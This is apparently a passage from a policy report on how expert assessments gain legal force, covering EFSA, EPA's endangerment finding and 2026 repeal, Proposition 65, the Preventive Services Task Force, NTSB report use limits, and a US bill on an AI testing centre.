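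EU food law requires the Commission to take EFSA's opinions into account, along with the precautionary principle and other legitimate factors. Companies generally can't sue over an EFSA opinion, because only the Commission's later decision is binding. They can sue over that decision, and a judge will then ask how it relates to the scientific advice.

The leading case on that question, *Pfizer v. Council*, began before EFSA existed. Farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Denmark banned this in January 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The Commission consulted its scientific committee on animal nutrition, which concluded that the Danish evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The EU's Council of ministers nevertheless withdrew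 permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics that December. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

In September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It reasoned that a scientific committee has expertise but no democratic mandate, so its opinion can't bind the institutions that answer politically for public health. But an institution that departs from the opinion must explain why, with reasons at least as scientifically serious as the opinion. It can rely on other evidence of similar weight or ask the same committee to look again.

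The Council met this test. It accepted much of the committee's account of how resistance could spread, but disagreed about whether that was enough to justify acting. It could also cite reports from the World Health Organization and several other bodies that recommended ending the use of such antibiotics to promote growth. The court added that the Council could act before the risk was proved, but not if the risk was purely hypothetical.

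Under the judgment, the committee could say how likely resistance was to spread, and the Council could decide how much of that risk to accept. A minister who wanted to claim that resistance could not spread at all would have needed strong evidence. Under this rule, politicians can more easily disagree with an assessor about what to do than about the facts.

EFSA's advice often leads to action. In May 2021 it concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned the additive eight months later. In 2023 EFSA found no critical area of concern that would prevent the EU from renewing its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. National governments did not reach the required majority for or against, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

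Separation from the Commission does not make EFSA independent of industry. Companies supply many of the studies it evaluates, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other agencies did not manage conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA has since tightened its rules, and a 2019 law required it to publish more of the industry studies.

### Speed, independence and the duty to answer

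The time between an assessment and a rule varies greatly, even for the same pair of bodies.

| Assessment | Rule that followed | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH on vinyl chloride, 1974 | OSHA limit, 1974 | 7 months |
| NIOSH on benzene, 1976 | OSHA limit, 1987 | 11 years |
| NIOSH on hexavalent chromium, 1975 | OSHA limit, 2006 | 30 years |
| NIOSH on silica, 1974 | OSHA limit, 2016 | Over 40 years |
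| IRIS on ethylene oxide, 2016 | EPA limits for sterilising plants, 2024 | 7 years |
| EFSA on titanium dioxide, 2021 | EU ban in food, 2022 | 8 months |

These are selected cases, and some of the decisions were much harder than others. Removing a colouring from food is simpler than cutting dust on every building site. The vinyl chloride case shows that separate bodies can move quickly. A company had just revealed that workers exposed to the chemical had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA wanted NIOSH's advice immediately. Work on IRIS's ethylene oxide figure took seven years to produce limits for sterilising plants, even though it took place inside the regulating agency.

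Being established by law may protect assessors better than distance from the regulator does. Congress never wrote IRIS into law, so EPA's leaders could give its work to other offices with a six-page memo. NIOSH exists by statute, so abolishing it would take an act of Congress. But the statute did not stop the health department from sending layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff in April 2025, although it later reversed many of them.

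A regulator can ignore an assessor, whatever the assessor's legal status or distance from the regulator. OSHA could leave a NIOSH recommendation unanswered for decades without having to say that it disagreed. Congress tried to prevent this in its 1977 mine safety law. Under the U.S. Code, when NIOSH recommends a rule on mines with supporting criteria, the Secretary of Labor must, within 60 days, refer the recommendation to an advisory committee, propose it as a rule, or publish a decision not to do so, with reasons.

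The mine regulator still did not adopt NIOSH's 1974 silica limit until 2024, eight years after OSHA did. A regulator with a duty to answer doesn't have to agree, and it can answer by referring the recommendation to a committee. The main benefit of the duty is that a regulator must refuse publicly and give reasons, which miners, companies and members of Congress can challenge.

The *Pfizer* rule is stricter about the quality of the reasons, but it has no deadline and helps only once an institution has made a decision that someone can challenge. The Commission has sometimes made no decision. A seed company applied in 2001 to grow a genetically modified maize in the EU, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The court could rule this way because the law on genetically modified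 crops required the Commission to take the next step. A regulator that must reply by a fixed date, with reasons as serious as the advice it rejects, would find it harder to ignore an assessor or dismiss its advice without good reason.

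## How does an assessment become a trigger for regulation?

A regulator that must respond to an assessment still makes the decision. Legislators who don't trust the regulator to decide can give the assessor's conclusion automatic legal effect. California did this with cancer warnings, and Congress did it with health insurance. But on greenhouse gases, Congress left EPA to adopt other bodies' science through its own finding. Automatic triggers can be faster, but they give opponents a reason to attack the assessor instead of the regulator.

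### How EPA adopted climate science

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA has some freedom in making that judgement, but once it finds that a pollutant meets this test, it must set standards.

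In 2003 EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act didn't cover climate change and that regulating would be unwise even if it did. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that EPA could decline to act only if it found that they don't contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it couldn't or wouldn't decide whether they do. EPA had also argued that regulation might weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries, but the Court thought this had nothing to do with whether the gases contribute to climate change.

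EPA made its endangerment finding for a group of six gases in December 2009. It drew on assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the federal programme that coordinates American climate research. States and companies sued, arguing among other things that EPA had improperly delegated its judgement to these bodies. American law does limit such delegation. In 2004, for example, the D.C. Circuit stopped the Federal Communications Commission from letting state regulators make a decision that Congress had assigned to the commission.

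In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit dismissed as "little more than a semantic trick" the argument that EPA had delegated its judgement to the bodies whose scientific assessments it used. EPA had examined how each body produced its assessment, reviewed the contents and considered how strong the scientific consensus was. It had then weighed the assessments alongside public comments to decide whether the evidence justified a finding. EPA had therefore used the assessments as evidence for its own judgement. The court didn't expect the agency to repeat the research, or to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question.

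This standard is fairly easy to meet. EPA had to show why the assessments were trustworthy and then answer the question in the statute. OSHA skipped the second step when it adopted NIOSH's benzene limit.

Companies also wanted EPA to consider the cost of regulation, its likely effectiveness and people's ability to adapt to a warmer climate before it made any finding. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Under section 202(a), EPA had to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger people and whether vehicles contribute to the danger. EPA considered cost later, when it wrote the standards.

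The vehicle standards then automatically triggered another requirement in the Act. As EPA had long read the law, once it regulated a pollutant from cars, any large stationary source of that pollutant needed a permit. "Large" meant more than 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the permit and the type of site. Congress had chosen these thresholds decades earlier with other pollutants in mind. Sites emit far more carbon dioxide than older pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, so millions of them exceeded the thresholds. EPA tried to start with sites emitting at least 75,000 or 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger these permits and that EPA had no power to rewrite the thresholds.

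### The 2026 repeal

EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its proposal the previous summer had included a scientific argument that relied partly on the Energy Department's climate report, but the final rule left that argument out. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision* quotes a footnote in which EPA wrote that it "is not relying" on the report for any part of the repeal.

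EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two grounds. First, EPA now says that section 202(a) does not authorise it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It argues that the section covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress would have had to clearly authorise anything so far-reaching. Second, EPA concludes that the standards were futile because they could not materially affect the climate.

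The first ground is purely legal, but the second depends on a factual claim. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding, Eliminates Federal Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2026), EPA concluded that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have a negligible effect on the global climate through 2100. Because that conclusion requires a climate model, *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) argues that the repeal still rests on a scientific conclusion. This is true of the second ground, the futility argument. In its proposal, EPA had questioned whether climate science was certain enough to support the finding. In the final rule, it dropped that argument and argued instead that one country's vehicles contribute too little to matter. EPA could win on its legal reading without proving this.

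EPA also now holds that it must consider cost and effectiveness when it decides whether greenhouse gases endanger people. Companies made a similar argument in 2012, and EPA said then that considering these factors would confuse a scientific question. If a court accepts EPA's new position, an agency could decline to find a danger because the remedy is expensive.

EPA may have dropped the scientific argument to give its opponents less to challenge, as Morgan Lewis suggests. A purely legal victory would also last longer. If EPA had found the science too weak, a later administration could have made a new finding from newer assessments. But if the Supreme Court agrees that section 202(a) doesn't cover climate change, only Congress could restore the power, according to experts quoted in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026). Until Congress did so, EPA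 couldn't use the IPCC's conclusions to regulate cars, however certain they became.

The 2007 ruling is an obvious obstacle to the legal argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls EPA's attempts to get around the ruling "wholly unpersuasive". That criticism carries some weight because its author once drafted a brief arguing for EPA's current reading of the Act. But three of the four dissenters from 2007 are still on the Court, and none of the five justices in the majority is.

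Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the repeal, and 24 states followed in March. Much of the early litigation concerned the futility modelling. Several challengers complained that EPA had relied on analysis done after public comment closed, and asked the agency to reopen the question. In late July some of them asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could respond before the main briefs, which EPA opposed (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). On 5 October the court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal during the lawsuit (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026), so the repeal remains in force. EPA has since repealed its limits on power plants too, and a coalition led by New York has challenged that decision (Setty, *Blue States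 Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, 2026).

Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies over climate damage, and the Justice Department wants the Supreme Court to stop the case, arguing that EPA is the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. That argument is hard to reconcile with a repeal in which EPA denies that it can regulate those gases from vehicles, as Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*.

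### Glyphosate and the California list

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, asks panels of scientists to classify possible causes of cancer as carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). The classification is based on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people. In the introduction to its reports, IARC (2006) made no recommendation on regulation or legislation and left both to governments and other international organisations.

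California's voters had already given IARC's conclusions legal force. In 1986 they passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known" to cause cancer and requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to one. The law incorporates part of the state's labour code, which refers to IARC. If an IARC classification meets the law's conditions, a state office called OEHHA must add the chemical to the list. OEHHA takes comments on whether the conditions apply, but it doesn't reconsider IARC's science. The duty to warn begins a year after listing.

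Exposure matters only at the end of this process. A business needn't warn if it can show that exposure to its product would cause no more than one extra cancer for every 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. OEHHA set the corresponding exposure at 1,100 micrograms a day for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. A company whose product exposes people to less than this may still have to prove so in court, because private groups can sue to enforce Proposition 65 and keep part of any penalty.

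IARC's experts placed glyphosate in Group 2A in March 2015. They found limited evidence that it causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it does in animals. Other official bodies soon disagreed. In November 2015, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. In 2016, a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found it unlikely to cause cancer in people exposed through their diet. EPA classed it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". OEHHA itself had reached a similar view in 2007, when it assessed glyphosate in drinking water.

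IARC assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer at any dose, while some of the other agencies assessed the risk at doses people actually encounter. That difference explains only part of the disagreement, because EFSA also assessed the hazard. The evidence differed too, since IARC considers only public research and the regulators also had unpublished company studies. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside EPA's conclusion, partly because EPA had departed from its own guidelines for assessing cancer.

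OEHHA listed glyphosate in July 2017 without having to explain why it preferred IARC's view to the others, as a regulator with an adoption step would have had to do. Monsanto argued in the state courts that California had unlawfully delegated lawmaking to a foreign body that was not accountable to Californians. An appeal court rejected this in 2018 because the voters had made the basic policy choice. OEHHA won without exercising its own judgement, whereas EPA had defeated a similar argument in 2012 by showing that it had done so.

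Farm groups and Monsanto had more success in federal court, where they argued that the warning violated their freedom of speech. American courts are lenient when the government makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and stricter when it requires anything else. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the glyphosate warning failed the lenient test. California had offered several versions, including one that mentioned EPA's contrary view. The majority thought every version still conveyed the message that glyphosate is unsafe, which it called "at best, disputed" (quoted in Inside Class Actions, *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement*, 2023).

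Under the stricter test, California had to show that the warning directly advanced its interest in protecting health. The court held that a warning about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" didn't do so, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*. Proposition 65 didn't require a regulatory finding to list glyphosate, but the lack of one helped defeat the warning. Glyphosate stays on the list, and because the case concerned what a state can make companies say, the ruling doesn't prevent California from restricting the chemical. Warnings about substances whose dangers regulators agree on should be easier to defend.

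Industry groups have also challenged how IARC works. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical makers, complained of conflicts of interest, missing studies and a lack of independent peer review, and wanted the agency's procedures completely overhauled. In 2018 Republicans on the House science committee questioned whether the United States should keep funding IARC. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) describes a growing tendency to dismiss evidence-based findings, particularly when they affect stakeholders' interests. The advisers recommended more transparency and full disclosure of conflicts of interest among the scientists who make the classifications.

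Some disputes are about single words. In 2012 a California court held that a "possibly carcinogenic" classification from IARC isn't always enough to list a chemical under Proposition 65, because the law voters passed covers chemicals "known" to cause cancer. IARC's choice of adjective, and its description of the animal evidence, can therefore determine whether thousands of products need a label. The preamble that IARC (2019) adopted also changed "carcinogenic risks" to "carcinogenic hazards" in the title of its report series. The new title describes the work better but has no effect on Proposition 65.

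It is harder to show that Proposition 65 caused these attacks. The glyphosate classification also threatened the chemical's approval in Europe and helped thousands of people with cancer sue Monsanto, so the company would have had good reason to dispute the classification even if California had ignored it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly group, complains about IARC's effects on both regulation and litigation.

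### The panel that decides what insurance covers

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of 16 volunteer experts who review evidence on screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs. Congress wrote that the panel's members and recommendations should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The panel grades each service, and an A or B means it recommends the service because the medical benefits clearly enough exceed the harms. For the panel's first quarter-century, its grades were advice that doctors and insurers could ignore.

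The Affordable Care Act of 2010 changed that by requiring most private insurers to cover any service the panel grades A or B, at no charge to the patient. Free colonoscopies and statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) now depend on these grades. The panel doesn't consider cost when it grades a service. That was reasonable when it was advising doctors, but under the Act a grade could commit insurers to large payments without anyone weighing the expense.

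Congress overrode one grade from the start. In November 2009 the panel had stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties, to widespread anger. Congress wrote into the Act that insurers should ignore that recommendation and follow the previous one, which it could do without arguing that the panel had misread the evidence.

The panel's legal status came into question over PrEP, a drug regimen that prevents HIV infection. The panel gave PrEP an A in June 2019. Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned business in Texas, and several other plaintiffs objected on religious grounds to paying for insurance that covered it. They also argued that the panel's members held their posts unconstitutionally. Under the US Constitution, anyone who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing position is an officer. The president must nominate the most senior officers and the Senate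 must confirm them. Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a Senate-confirmed official supervises. The Senate had not confirmed any of the panel's members.

This argument would have failed before 2010, because someone who only gives advice doesn't exercise an officer's authority. Once the grades bound insurers, the government had to accept that the members were officers. To save the requirement for free coverage, it argued that they were inferior officers because the health secretary controls them. The Biden administration took this position and the Trump administration kept it.

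In June 2025, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*. It held that the health secretary can dismiss members at will, and can review and block their recommendations before they take effect. The Court found both powers compatible with the independence Congress had promised. The ruling preserved patients' free services and gave the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a clear legal basis for controlling the members who choose those services.

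A reasonable argument for this outcome is that a decision that raises everyone's insurance premiums should involve someone voters can hold responsible, and they can't hold 16 volunteers responsible. But the secretary can change what insurers must cover by replacing the experts, without having to explain in public what was wrong with the old experts' science.

Kennedy soon used his authority. His department cancelled the panel's July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the November one. In May 2026 he removed two of the panel's leaders. According to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026), he appointed eight new members that September, enough to fill half the seats, and the panel, which normally meets three times a year, had not met for at least a year.

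Earlier task force members had mostly been primary care doctors, but the new ones include radiologists, gastroenterologists and cardiologists (Stein, *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*, 2026). Critics fear that specialists will recommend too many of the tests their own fields perform, leading to more false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. The administration had not released information about the new members' financial interests. Stein also reports that several had questioned the safety of COVID-19 vaccines or medical treatment for transgender patients. The health department defended one of them, a Florida paediatrician, by citing his "experience analyzing and assessing evidence" (WUSF, *Pensacola pediatrician appointed to federal health task force*, 2026).

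These appointments don't show that the panel will make bad recommendations, and none of the reports identifies a grade the new members have changed. The specialists might well expand free coverage. But a lenient or hostile panel would affect patients quickly. If it lowers a grade to C, insurers no longer have to offer the service for free, and no official has to justify the change.

### Where the fight moves

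These cases suggest that when an assessor's conclusions have automatic legal force, people fight over its membership, wording and legal status. Braidwood is the strongest evidence, since the constitutional question arose only because Congress had made the grades binding. The dispute over "known" and "possibly" in California also follows directly from the trigger. The evidence on membership is weaker. Reuters notes that Kennedy has reshaped several federal health bodies, including the committee that advises on vaccines. That committee's recommendations also bind insurers, so it fits the pattern. But politicians sometimes interfere with an assessor simply because they dislike its influence. EPA's leaders dismantled IRIS, and the White House pushed out a director of CAISI, though neither body's results had automatic force.

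An adoption step doesn't stop officials from choosing assessors who suit them either. The Energy Department recruited its own climate authors in 2025 partly because an assessment that suited the administration would have helped EPA repeal the endangerment finding. But EPA would have had to defend any use of their report, and it chose not to rely on it. To repeal the finding, EPA also had to publish a proposal, take public comments and give written reasons, and it must now defend the repeal in court. Kennedy could change half the Task Force without taking any of these steps.

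The adoption step was slow at EPA, which took two years and eight months after the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling to make its finding. The first vehicle standards took effect just over a year later. Most insurers had to cover PrEP by January 2021, about 19 months after it received its A grade, without anyone having to write a rule about the drug. Insurers also knew in advance what an A would mean. A trigger like this would have helped workers exposed to silica dust, because OSHA could not then have left NIOSH's recommendation unadopted for four decades.

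A trigger can also be slow. California took 28 months to list glyphosate after IARC classified it, partly because Monsanto sued, and a judge blocked the warning requirement before it took effect. Triggers probably save the most time when regulators broadly agree with the assessor, as they do about asbestos or tobacco smoke, but those are also the cases in which a regulator would most easily justify a decision to adopt the assessment.

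Braidwood makes it difficult for Congress to let an independent assessor's conclusions trigger regulation. Federal experts whose conclusions bind other people must either be confirmed by the Senate or work under an official who has been. Congress could require Senate confirmation for members of an AI testing panel, but that would make every appointment a political contest. It could put the panel under a cabinet secretary's control, with the risks that the Task Force now faces. Or it could keep the panel advisory and require a regulator to adopt its conclusions before they take legal effect. States have more freedom because the Appointments Clause covers only federal officers. This is one reason California can still attach legal consequences to the conclusions of the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

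## Can a statute limit how a report may be used?

Instead of creating an automatic trigger, Congress can enact a use limit, which bars the use of a report, or the information behind it, for a named purpose. A use limit gives firmer protection than a disclaimer because judges have to apply it whatever they think of the report. But it covers only the purposes Congress names, which have varied. Accident investigators' reports can't be used in damages suits, though regulators may use them freely. A pending bill on the American AI testing centre would keep companies' information from regulators but wouldn't restrict its use in damages suits.

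### Keeping accident reports out of damages suits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it can't write or enforce safety rules. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of its accident report in "a civil action for damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". This bar dates back at least to the aviation law of 1958. In the Beech case, a jury could hear a Navy investigator's opinion that pilot error had probably caused the crash, but the statute would have excluded the same opinion if it had come from an NTSB report.

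The usual justification for limiting how a report may be used is that investigators need help from the people who know the aircraft best. The NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations, and their engineers would presumably be more guarded if the report could decide a lawsuit against their employer. Jurors might also defer to an official conclusion about the cause instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

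Litigants may use the factual reports that the board's investigators write, but not the board's own report, which contains its finding of probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the two. A widow suing an engine maker could show the jury an investigator's measurements of a cracked turbine blade, but she would have to hire her own expert to testify that the crack caused the crash, and that expert couldn't just repeat the board's conclusion. In a case involving the helicopter company Olympic Air, a federal court in Washington state struck the board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The equivalent law for railways, *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, also covers accident reports that the railway companies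 file.

The bar also makes it harder to sue the NTSB. In April 2006 a private plane crashed near an airport in Indiana, killing the pilot, Georgina Joshi, and her four passengers. The NTSB concluded that her actions during the approach had probably caused the crash. Her father, Yatish Joshi, brought a claim against the government over its air traffic control. The government settled, acknowledging that a court could find that controllers' negligence was a cause. He also hired engineers, who concluded from radar data and other records that a second aircraft had probably got in her way. The NTSB thought their methods were flawed and refused to change its report.

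In *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2015), the D.C. Circuit dismissed Joshi's challenge to a Board report because the report lacked the legal consequences that final agency action requires. One reason it lacked them was that the statute bars anyone from using the report in a damages suit. The court accepted that Joshi might have suffered harm to his reputation, finances and feelings, but called these practical rather than legal consequences. It contrasted the report with findings by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on whether a proposed structure near an airport would be a hazard. Those findings are also technically advice, but courts can review them because the FAA intends them to affect construction and the broadcasting regulator relies on them when it grants permits.

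In return, nobody could use the report in a damages suit against the estate of Joshi's daughter. But the NTSB still officially attributes the crash to her, and Joshi cannot make a court examine his evidence. An AI developer whose model did badly in a test would face the same problem under a similar law, probably with more money at stake.

### The duty to answer the NTSB

The bar doesn't apply to regulators, and the D.C. Circuit noted that agencies use NTSB reports when they decide whether more safety rules are necessary. Federal law requires the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, to reply in writing within 90 days when the NTSB sends a recommendation. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable or reasons for refusing. Mine regulators must respond to NIOSH recommendations in a similar way.

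The NTSB has long reported that recipients act on more than 80% of its recommendations. This is a good record, but the figure counts a revised checklist the same as new equipment for a whole industry, and it includes recommendations that took decades to carry out. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. Recipients act on other recommendations much faster. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB urgently recommended closing a stretch of helicopter route whenever aircraft were using certain runways, and the FAA agreed within days.

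The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial explosions and toxic leaks, has nearly the same legal design. Congress barred the use of the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations in damages suits, and gave EPA and the Labor Department 180 days to answer its recommendations. The board has had much less effect on regulation. In 2006 it recommended a federal standard on combustible dust, after three dust explosions in 2003 had killed 14 people. Two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 more. OSHA, part of the Labor Department, began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017.

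The use limit also didn't guarantee cooperation. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas after the rig exploded in 2010, and the board needed an appeals court ruling in 2014 to enforce them. The NTSB has the same kind of use limit, so the limit can't explain why the NTSB has so much more influence. The Chemical Safety Board has roughly a tenth of the NTSB's staff, and the Trump administration proposed closing it in 2025. Aircraft makers also expect to work with the NTSB again after the next crash, while a chemical plant may deal with the Chemical Safety Board only once. Both boards can compel companies to produce evidence, so neither shows what a use limit would achieve for an evaluator that relies on voluntary cooperation.

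### Investigations that don't assign blame

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This limits what investigators set out to do, but it doesn't keep their reports out of court. In Rogers v Hoyle (2014), the English Court of Appeal let the family of a man killed in a vintage biplane use the official British report on the crash in their claim against the pilot. The judges thought a trial judge could decide how much weight to give it. A British claimant could presumably make a similar argument for using a UK AISI evaluation, since no statute bars its use.

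Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal body to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November 2026 two House members introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-related ones. The board would have no power to regulate or enforce.

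Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on how it would limit liability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. That resembles the international aviation rule, and a plaintiff might still be able to offer the review as evidence. But ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. A statute worded that way would protect companies more than the NTSB's bar does, because it would also cover criminal cases.

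### Information that people volunteer

Many near misses leave no wreckage, so investigators learn of them only if someone reports them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

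The FAA then invited pilots and controllers to report such incidents. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, began collecting the reports instead. NASA has received more than two million reports, and removes the names before it shares any. The FAA's rules bar it from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. The FAA can still learn from the reports that a procedure confuses pilots, and change it. Many airlines also run programmes in which employees report mistakes to a joint committee of the airline, the union and the FAA, which can choose retraining over punishment.

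Pilots' voluntary reporting is the best evidence that a use limit can draw out information, but pilots gain more from it than companies would, because a pilot who reports a mistake can also avoid a penalty for it. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Before the 2025 collision in Washington, voluntary reports and the FAA's own data had recorded years of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport. Nothing prevented the FAA from using those records to change the helicopter routes.

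The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies the same idea to companies. A company can volunteer "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address from which someone is sending malware, and nobody can sue it for sharing them in the way the Act allows. The Act also bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using these indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. However, a regulator with specific powers over cyber threats may use the indicators to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" on information systems.

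If a bank reports an attack that got in through an old type of password system, its regulator can't use the report to penalise the bank for lawfully using that system. But if ten banks report the same kind of attack, the regulator may take that into account when it writes new security rules for all banks. The Act also leaves other reporting duties in place, so a bank that must report a breach under another law must still do so, even if it has already volunteered the facts.

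The Act was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire six days later. It had first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, then renewed it in a spending bill that the president signed on 3 February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the Act. In September, Congress extended it to 11 December in another temporary funding law, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

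In early December, negotiators were discussing more temporary funding into late March, but The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) described the outcome as undecided. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

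Defense One reports that industry groups expect companies to share less if the Act lapses, and that federal cyber officials say a lapse would disrupt sharing. A count of what companies shared during the autumn 2025 lapse would be stronger evidence than the industry groups' warning, because companies benefit from the Act's protection.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, replaced the original text. Under the substitute, the centre would evaluate AI systems that matter to national or economic security. Developers located outside "foreign adversary" countries could sign voluntary agreements to have their systems tested, but the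 centre couldn't compel anyone to hand over a model.

The bill does not give the centre's director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", but another law could. The clause is therefore weaker than *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* suggests, which describes it as prohibiting the centre from exercising such authority. The clause also doesn't stop a regulator elsewhere from adopting the centre's conclusions.

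A separate clause would limit the use of information that a company gives the director for the centre's work. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The information would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the director couldn't make it public without the company's consent.

The ban in H.R. 9363 resembles the one in the 2015 cybersecurity act but omits the exceptions. Suppose a developer tells the centre that its safeguards fail when a user splits an attack into small, innocent-looking steps. Under a law like the 2015 act, a regulator with the right powers could use this information to write a general rule about safeguards. Under H.R. 9363, the developer could argue that the rule can't apply to it, because the rule would regulate the company that supplied the information.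 Its competitors would still have to comply. A court might well look for a way to avoid this result, but there is little in the bill's wording to support one.

The 2015 act protects only a company's lawful activities and what it does to comply with mandatory standards. H.R. 9363 protects any related "activity", without requiring it to be lawful, and has no clause preserving duties to report under other laws. A developer that was required to report a serious incident to a state, and gave the centre the same facts, might claim that the state could no longer act on them. That would be a strained reading of the bill, but Congress included a sentence in the 2015 act to rule out the same argument.

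The protection covers only the entity that supplied the information. The bill defines a "covered entity" as one with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate these AI systems, so the term includes independent testers. If a testing firm sent the centre damaging findings about a developer's model, governments could use them to regulate the developer but not the testing firm.

| Protected material | In a damages suit | To write general rules | To act against the supplier or subject |
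|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB accident report | Barred | Allowed | Not barred outside damages suits |
| Pilots' reports to NASA | Not barred, but NASA removes names | Allowed | Barred in FAA enforcement, except for accidents and crimes |
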